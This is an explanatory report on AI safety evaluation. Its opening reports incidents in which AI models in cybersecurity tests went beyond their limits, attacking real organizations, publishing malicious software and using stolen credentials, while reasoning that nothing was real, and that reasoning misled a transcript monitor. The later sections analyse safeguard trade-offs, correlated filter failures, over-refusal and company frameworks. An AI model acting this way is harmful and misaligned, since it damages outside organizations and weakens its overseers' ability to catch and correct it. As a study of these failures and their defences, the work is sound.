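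The models did real but limited damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization, and an early version of Opus 4.6 caused the incident found later. When Anthropic tried to contact the first organizations affected, the two it reached had not noticed anything.

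In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed that everything they saw was part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Its new assessment identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

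The best evidence for the new judgment came from rerunning parts of the incidents with altered details. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's actions, though the model more often noted that it might be doing harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 given the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to identify a real system. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified a company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In the original incident, the research model stopped by itself after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

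Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no aim beyond the assigned task. It therefore considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. This is a company's assessment of its own product, although a fairly self-critical one. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

In these incidents, the models behaved badly in the real world because they believed, or claimed to believe, that they were in a test. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that a model will behave well in a test and badly outside it. Anthropic suggests that Claude may lean toward concluding it is in a test whenever it is unsure, because much of its training takes place in simulations. A developer therefore can't assume that bad behavior in an obvious simulation is harmless.

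Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and changed how it runs them. A program now watches for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model as it works. They also have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear even if the network turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model would have to interpret it. The UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-6 Astra support this change, since explicitly ruling out internet access nearly eliminated that model's attacks on outside projects.

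Anthropic also turned the incidents into new tests. In one, the only way to complete the exercise is to go outside its limits.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 at cyberattacks but did serious harm less than half as often, so the harm rates don't depend on ability alone. Anthropic thinks better training is part of the reason. After it gave a partly trained Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, the model typically scored 2 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released version. The harm rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The newer models also did serious harm only after stating, correctly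 in these tests, that the situation was a simulation.

A test of Anthropic's monitors found a weakness that no benchmark of the model alone would have revealed. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic has since added a second monitor for similar incidents and plans to make the first one less susceptible to such reasoning.

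## Assessing a set of methods together

Developers combine these methods. One chatbot may depend on preference training, honesty training, two filters and a monitor, and changing any of them can weaken another or duplicate its work. To choose a set, a developer needs to know how the methods affect each harm, both individually and together. Tests can measure these effects, but they can't show how much each harm should count.

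### Building the grid

A developer can record the results in a grid, with a row for each method and a column for each harm. Building the grid takes five steps.

1. List the harms, and say who suffers each one. "Bias" is too vague to test, but "the screening tool gives lower scores to job applications written in dialect" is specific enough.
2. Choose a measure for each harm. For a present harm, it should be as close as possible to the damage itself, such as the number of customers wrongly denied a refund. For a catastrophic risk it will be a proxy, so the grid should also note what the proxy leaves out.
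3. Apply each method to the same model and record the change in every measure, including those the method was not meant to affect.
4. Work out how much of each change comes from a general gain in ability.
5. Test the methods in combination.

Every entry needs a sign to show whether the method reduces or increases the harm. The entanglement measure for steering lacks one. Untested cells should stay empty. If nobody has tested an honesty method for dialect bias, entering zero would wrongly suggest that it has no effect.

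The adjustment for ability matters because scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with ability. Suppose an old model conceals something in 20% of test tasks, and its successor, which has had honesty training, does so in 12%. If the successor would have concealed something in 15% without that training, only 3 of the 8 percentage points of improvement are due to the training. Developers can make this comparison if they keep a version from before the training, but outsiders usually can't.

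Even the choice of columns gives some harms more weight than others. If a grid has nine tests of stereotypes and one of covert action, and the developer counts them equally, stereotypes get 90% of the weight without anyone having argued for it. The developer can avoid this by averaging the tests for each harm before combining the harms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 17 kinds of technical safeguard in something close to a grid, with a few sentences on what each achieves and where it falls short. For example, it describes content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but as needing extra computing power and being vulnerable to some attacks. The report doesn't give separate results for each harm, and it has no section on bias because it concentrates on risks from the most capable systems.

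### Choosing one method

Suppose a developer can afford only one of three methods, with these invented results.

| Method | Cut in present harm | Cut in catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | 8% | 4% |

C does worse than both A and B on each harm, so nobody should choose it, however they weigh the two harms. Decision theorists say that A and B dominate C. Looking for dominated methods is a good way to start, because it can rule out options before anyone argues about values.

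Some of C's disadvantages are small enough to be measurement error. But even if C really cut the proxy by 6%, it would beat A only for someone who gave present harm less than about 3% of the weight, and that person would prefer B anyway.

Choosing between A and B does require weights. If present harm gets weight $w$ and the catastrophic proxy gets the rest, a method that cuts them by $p$ and $c$ has the value

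$$V = w\,p + (1-w)\,c$$

A is better than B when

$$40w + 5(1-w) > 10w + 40(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $30w > 35(1-w)$, so A wins only if $w$ is above 35/65, or about 54%. A committee whose members favored weights anywhere from 10% to 50% could therefore agree on B without settling on a weight. At the 54% threshold, one percentage point off the first measure is worth slightly more than one point off the second. This threshold applies only to these two methods and measures.

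### What the disagreement over weights is about

Part of the disagreement is about how to compare a frequent harm with a rare but far more severe one. The usual method is to multiply severity by probability, which only works if the probability is roughly known. Suppose a biased health algorithm causes 3,000 deaths a year, and a possible engineered epidemic would kill 100 million people. The epidemic's expected deaths are 1,000 a year if its annual probability is 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The first figure is lower than the algorithm's toll and the second is higher, and nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish the two probabilities.

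NVIDIA has tried to put unlike risks on one scale. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the company's formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

The frequency score ranges from 1 to 4. The other four scores range from 0.5 to 2 and are higher for hazards that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The total therefore lies between 1 and 64.

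The formula uses duration and speed of onset in place of severity, and has no term for how many people a hazard would hurt or how badly. A hazard with a very low probability can't score above 16, even if it would kill millions, while a frequent, gradual and hard-to-detect form of discrimination could score 18. That ranking, which some people would welcome, results from leaving out the number of victims and reducing all probabilities to four levels. The scores also look more exact than they are. In a sample entry, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards, but the formula can't produce 49, and the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64.

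People also disagree about how much to trust a proxy. If only a fraction $k$ of an improvement in the proxy carries over to the real risk, B's 40% counts as $40k$ and A's 5% as $5k$. With equal weights, B is better only if $k$ is above 86%, but if catastrophe gets three-quarters of the weight, B is better once $k$ is above 29%. Two people who care equally about both harms can still disagree about A and B because one of them doubts that the test predicts the real risk.

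In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, defend acting on uncertain evidence. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that developers can't wait for a severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. They still put off the most speculative risks and concentrate on those where they can foresee how AI might gain the necessary abilities.

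Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, gives far more weight to what it can observe. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) objects that research on AI and biological weapons ignores the steps after obtaining information and doesn't systematically compare chatbots with the internet. When it announced the framework, it wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". Cohere's objection is a good reason to discount a weak proxy, but ignoring the proxy amounts to setting $k$ to zero, which the lack of evidence doesn't justify either.

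The remaining dispute is over who sets the weights. At present it is mostly the companies:

- At Cohere, the chief executive has delegated the final decision on whether a model is safe to release to the chief scientist.
- At OpenAI, an internal group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.
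- At Anthropic, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy.

Silva and Oduro object that companies design these rules internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting the communities affected. Outside review would only partly address this objection, because reviewers can check whether a company estimated a risk properly without asking whether it counted the right harms. A sensible approach would leave the estimates to specialists and give the people who bear the harms a say in how much each harm counts. Biologists, for example, know more about pathogens than job applicants do, but they have no special authority on how much unfair rejection of applicants is acceptable.

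### Adding up harms or limiting each one

A weighted sum lets a large reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. Suppose the developer adds a third column to the grid for refusals of harmless requests.

| Method | Present harm | Catastrophic proxy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40% | −5% | +1% |
| B | −10% | −40% | +12% |
| C | −8% | −4% | 0% |

With weights of 40%, 50% and 10%, B scores 22.8, A 18.4 and C 5.2, so B ranks first despite its extra refusals. If a developer instead rules out any method that worsens a harm by more than 5%, B fails until its refusals are fixed, and A ranks first. C is no longer strictly dominated, since it alone adds no refusals, but it ranks first only if refusals get more than about 74% of the weight and present harm gets less than about 3%.

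The argument for a limit is fairness. The people who benefit from a method are often different from the people it harms, and a weighted sum hides this. If a filter prevents many attacks by blocking the ordinary speech of a minority, that minority may reasonably refuse to give up that speech for everyone else's safety. The limit should therefore apply to the worst-affected group as well as to the average.

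A limit can also be too rigid. If the model originally refused only 0.5% of harmless requests, a 12% rise brings the rate to 0.56%, and rejecting B would give up a large improvement to avoid a very small increase in refusals. The limit should therefore take account of absolute rates. It also cannot be zero, because test results vary by chance. If a developer checks 20 unrelated harms, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a deterioration, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so.

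Cohere already uses a version of this rule. Its "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant regression from earlier released versions. This prevents a good average from hiding a clear deterioration, but it allows a slow decline if developers compare each model only with its immediate predecessor. If one harm grew by 3% with every release and nobody considered that significant, it would be 34% higher after ten releases. Also comparing each new model with a fixed reference would catch this.

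The two rules work better together. A developer can first reject any option that breaks a limit, then rank the rest by weighted sum and show how the ranking changes with the weights. Choosing the limits also requires value judgments, but limits are easier to debate in public than a formula. For example, customers can understand and object to a limit of "no more than one extra wrongful refusal per thousand customers."

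### When safeguards fail together

If a developer can afford both A and B, the combined benefit depends on how the methods interact. If each removes the same share of whatever harm remains, present harm falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of its original level and the proxy to 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%, cuts of 46% and 43%. If B only fixes cases that A would have fixed, the cut in present harm stays at 40%. The methods could also interfere with each other and do worse together than either does alone. C is a worse choice than A or B as a replacement, but it might be worth adding to them if it is cheap and works on cases they miss.

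Seven methods allow 127 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. Developers can instead test the full set they intend to use and then remove one method at a time, which takes eight tests. A method is probably redundant if removing it changes nothing. However, these tests can miss the importance of two methods that can substitute for each other, because removing only one would have no visible effect.

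The important measure for a set of safeguards that block attacks is how often they all fail on the same attack. If the first safeguard misses a share $m$ of attacks, and the second misses a share $s$ of those, then the share that gets past both is $m \times s$. When each safeguard misses 10% of all attacks, 1% get past both if their failures are independent, and 10% do if they miss the same attacks.

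| Overlap between their misses | Share of the first's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Half shared | 50% | 5% |
| All shared | 100% | 10% |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only in the first row. If half the misses are shared, the share of attacks that succeed is five times that product, and if all of them are, the second safeguard adds nothing. To find $s$, testers can run the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first. If the first missed 100 of 1,000 attacks, they would count how many of those 100 the second stops.

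The *International AI Safety Report* recommends several independent layers of protection, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which prevent more infections together than any one does alone. But AI safeguards often aren't independent. An attacker who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions may get past both a request filter and an answer filter for the same reason. When Mythos 5 broke into systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, it concluded that nothing was real, and its reasoning also misled the monitor reading it.

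Shared failures are especially dangerous when someone is looking for them. An attacker who finds one of the 5% of techniques that get past both safeguards can reuse and share it, so the success rate among determined attackers may be much higher than 5%. Job applicants who write in dialect aren't searching for weaknesses in the screening software, so an average failure rate describes their risk better, provided the test cases resemble real applications.

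Extra layers also block more harmless requests. Suppose two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and either one can stop a request. Together they block about 2% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if their errors are identical. Filters with overlapping errors therefore raise fewer false alarms but let more attacks through. If both filters wrongly blocked requests in the same dialect, adding the second would cause few extra false alarms, but all the false alarms would affect speakers of that dialect.

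Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups share fewer blind spots. They would also give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. The same idea applies to present harms, where testers who speak the relevant dialect are more likely to notice mistakes that all the filters make.

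### What companies' frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks, AI companies' own rules for serious risks from their most capable models, often contain if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security and restrict and monitor the model's use.

The *International AI Safety Report* compares the 2025 versions of 12 frameworks. Ten of them list risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, which supports Silva and Oduro's claim that most frameworks have no trigger for it. Several companies have since revised their rules, so this count may be out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.4 by July.

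Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Both companies cover discrimination, but neither sets a level of bias at which it must act.

NVIDIA lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that frontier models may present and names two public tests of biased language, BBQ and BOLD, but no result on those tests triggers any action. Instead, NVIDIA gives each model a risk level from 1 to 5 based on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Every frontier model gets level 5 because its capabilities are broad, and level 5 requires a detailed assessment and approval by a committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. The committee would therefore review a frontier model whether or not it was biased. Silva and Oduro write that discrimination "escalates" to this review, which goes further than NVIDIA's text. NVIDIA also stated in its framework that it was not developing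 frontier models at the time.

Cohere comes closer to having a trigger. It rates discriminatory outcomes in hiring as high in both likelihood and severity, and the use of its models to write malware as low in likelihood. It tests new versions on BOLD and investigates any regression before release, so a significant rise in biased language should delay a launch, but a model as biased as its predecessor would pass. Cohere also recognizes that over-refusal can be discriminatory, for instance if a model more often refuses to summarize résumés that aren't in English.

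OpenAI's rules help explain why other companies leave discrimination out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Discrimination is plausible and measurable, and many people would call it severe, but it is not novel. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

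This division is defensible because a framework can reasonably concentrate on risks that other rules don't cover. Discrimination in hiring and lending is already illegal in many places, as Cohere notes in mentioning its customers' legal duties, while no comparable body of law existed for AI-designed weapons. But an employer that buys a model may not be able to examine or retrain it, so the developer is often the only one who can fix the cause of any discrimination.

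Omissions may also spread, because governments build on company frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Frameworks could cover discrimination under fundamental rights, which METR's sample *Safety & Security Framework* (2025) includes in its review of risks. Its examples include freedom of expression and the concentration of power, but not discrimination.

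A framework can also cover a risk without controlling it. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that frameworks rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, and that no standard outside audits exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the updated frameworks of five leading companies still "have weak teeth", partly because it is sometimes unclear who has the authority to decide. Adding a column for discrimination would achieve little if no result in it could stop a release.

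*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a model for comparing safety frameworks. It scores each company against 65 weighted criteria adapted from AI and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria only assess a company's plans for managing catastrophic risks, so a good score doesn't show that its safeguards work or that its models treat people fairly.

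### Safety cases and expert agreement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can combine results that can't be measured on one scale. For example, a developer might argue separately that a hiring assistant treats speakers of different dialects alike and that it won't leak applicants' data, with evidence for each claim.

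Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that a model can't cause the harm because it lacks the necessary capability. If the model has the capability, the developer needs to use red-teaming to argue that the safeguards are strong enough to keep attackers from using it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, researchers don't yet know how to turn this into an estimate of overall risk.

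A developer can rarely use an inability case to rule out bias, because almost any model that can read a job application can treat two applicants differently. Instead, the developer has to measure what the model does. This standard is harder to meet, since a model can't pass by being incompetent, but easier to test, because the developer can check the argument against real decisions.

Writing one safety case for several harms would also expose shared points of failure. If the arguments about fraud, weapons and scheming all rely on the same monitor, a reader can see that one fault in it would undermine all three. The weakness of safety cases is that the developer usually decides what counts as "acceptably" safe, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is no established way to check that decision before release.

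Experts could suggest weights, but they may agree on what to study without agreeing on how to trade one harm against another. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research into areas such as assessing risks and building trustworthy systems. It is a consensus document, not a survey of how many percentage points of one harm experts would accept to reduce another. Such a survey would need to include AI ethics researchers, AI safety researchers and the people affected, because the two fields seldom work together and a poll of either would largely reflect its own priorities.

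### Shared methods or separate programs

A method that reduces both kinds of harm may still be a poor use of money. Suppose one project cuts a present harm by 50% and doesn't change a proxy for catastrophic risk, while another cuts the proxy by 50% and doesn't change the present harm. A shared method that costs the same as either project cuts both by 20%. If each is scored by a weighted average of the two percentage reductions, the shared method always scores 20 and the better of the two specialized projects scores at least 25, so no choice of weights makes the shared method best.

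If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the budget between the specialized projects cuts both harms by 25%. That is a better compromise between people with opposite priorities than the shared method, because both harms fall further. To justify its cost, the shared method would need to cut both harms by more than 25%, unless the specialized projects can't run at half size. Developers should therefore compare a shared method with a split budget, not only with doing nothing.

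Shah and colleagues give a technical argument for specializing. They divide risks by cause, because the cause determines which safeguards make sense. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the risk. A test for scheming has to allow for a model that hides its behavior, but a test for unfair loan decisions usually doesn't, so a team that does both might do one badly.

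Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate communities can pursue their own lines of inquiry without forcing them into a weak synthesis. Dividing the labor also lets people work in the same institutions without first resolving their deepest disagreements. But nobody may take responsibility for problems that involve both fields, researchers may reinvent each other's tools, and organizations may borrow the other side's language without changing what they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor joint work on specific shared problems and leave open whether the communities should merge.

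Teams could reasonably stay specialized but test their methods on each other's measures. A team that trains a model not to scheme, for example, could also test it for bias with little extra work. This would fill empty cells in the grid without requiring every project to target both kinds of harm.

### Resilience outside the model

Some of the best protection may come from entirely outside the AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk. By resilience they mean society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

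In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they develop the case by arguing that keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. They estimate that models anyone can download or use are only months behind the most advanced ones. Restrictions can therefore give people time to prepare, but enforcing them for longer would require increasing control over research and publication.

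Their main precedent is computer security. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, companies improved their software, distributed fixes faster and paid people to report weaknesses, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that automatically find flaws, far faster than people can, have been free for years, and defenders use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless governments invest in their defenses.

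For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and other biological products, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help no matter where an attacker got the information. They are also less likely to fail in the same cases as an AI company's safeguards, because a prompt that gets past a chatbot's filters doesn't disguise an order for dangerous DNA. An order-screening program that misses 10% of cases could therefore add more protection than a second chatbot filter with the same miss rate, so it belongs in its own row of the grid.

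Resilience is a less convincing answer to loss of control. An attacker with a pathogen recipe still has to obtain materials and equipment, which gives defenders several chances to intervene, but a highly capable AI system acting against people might give them fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control without any technical breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that control is not enough unless the system's goals are also aligned with people's, and that it is a mistake to give risks low priority because they seem speculative or distant.

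Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many organizations, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order.
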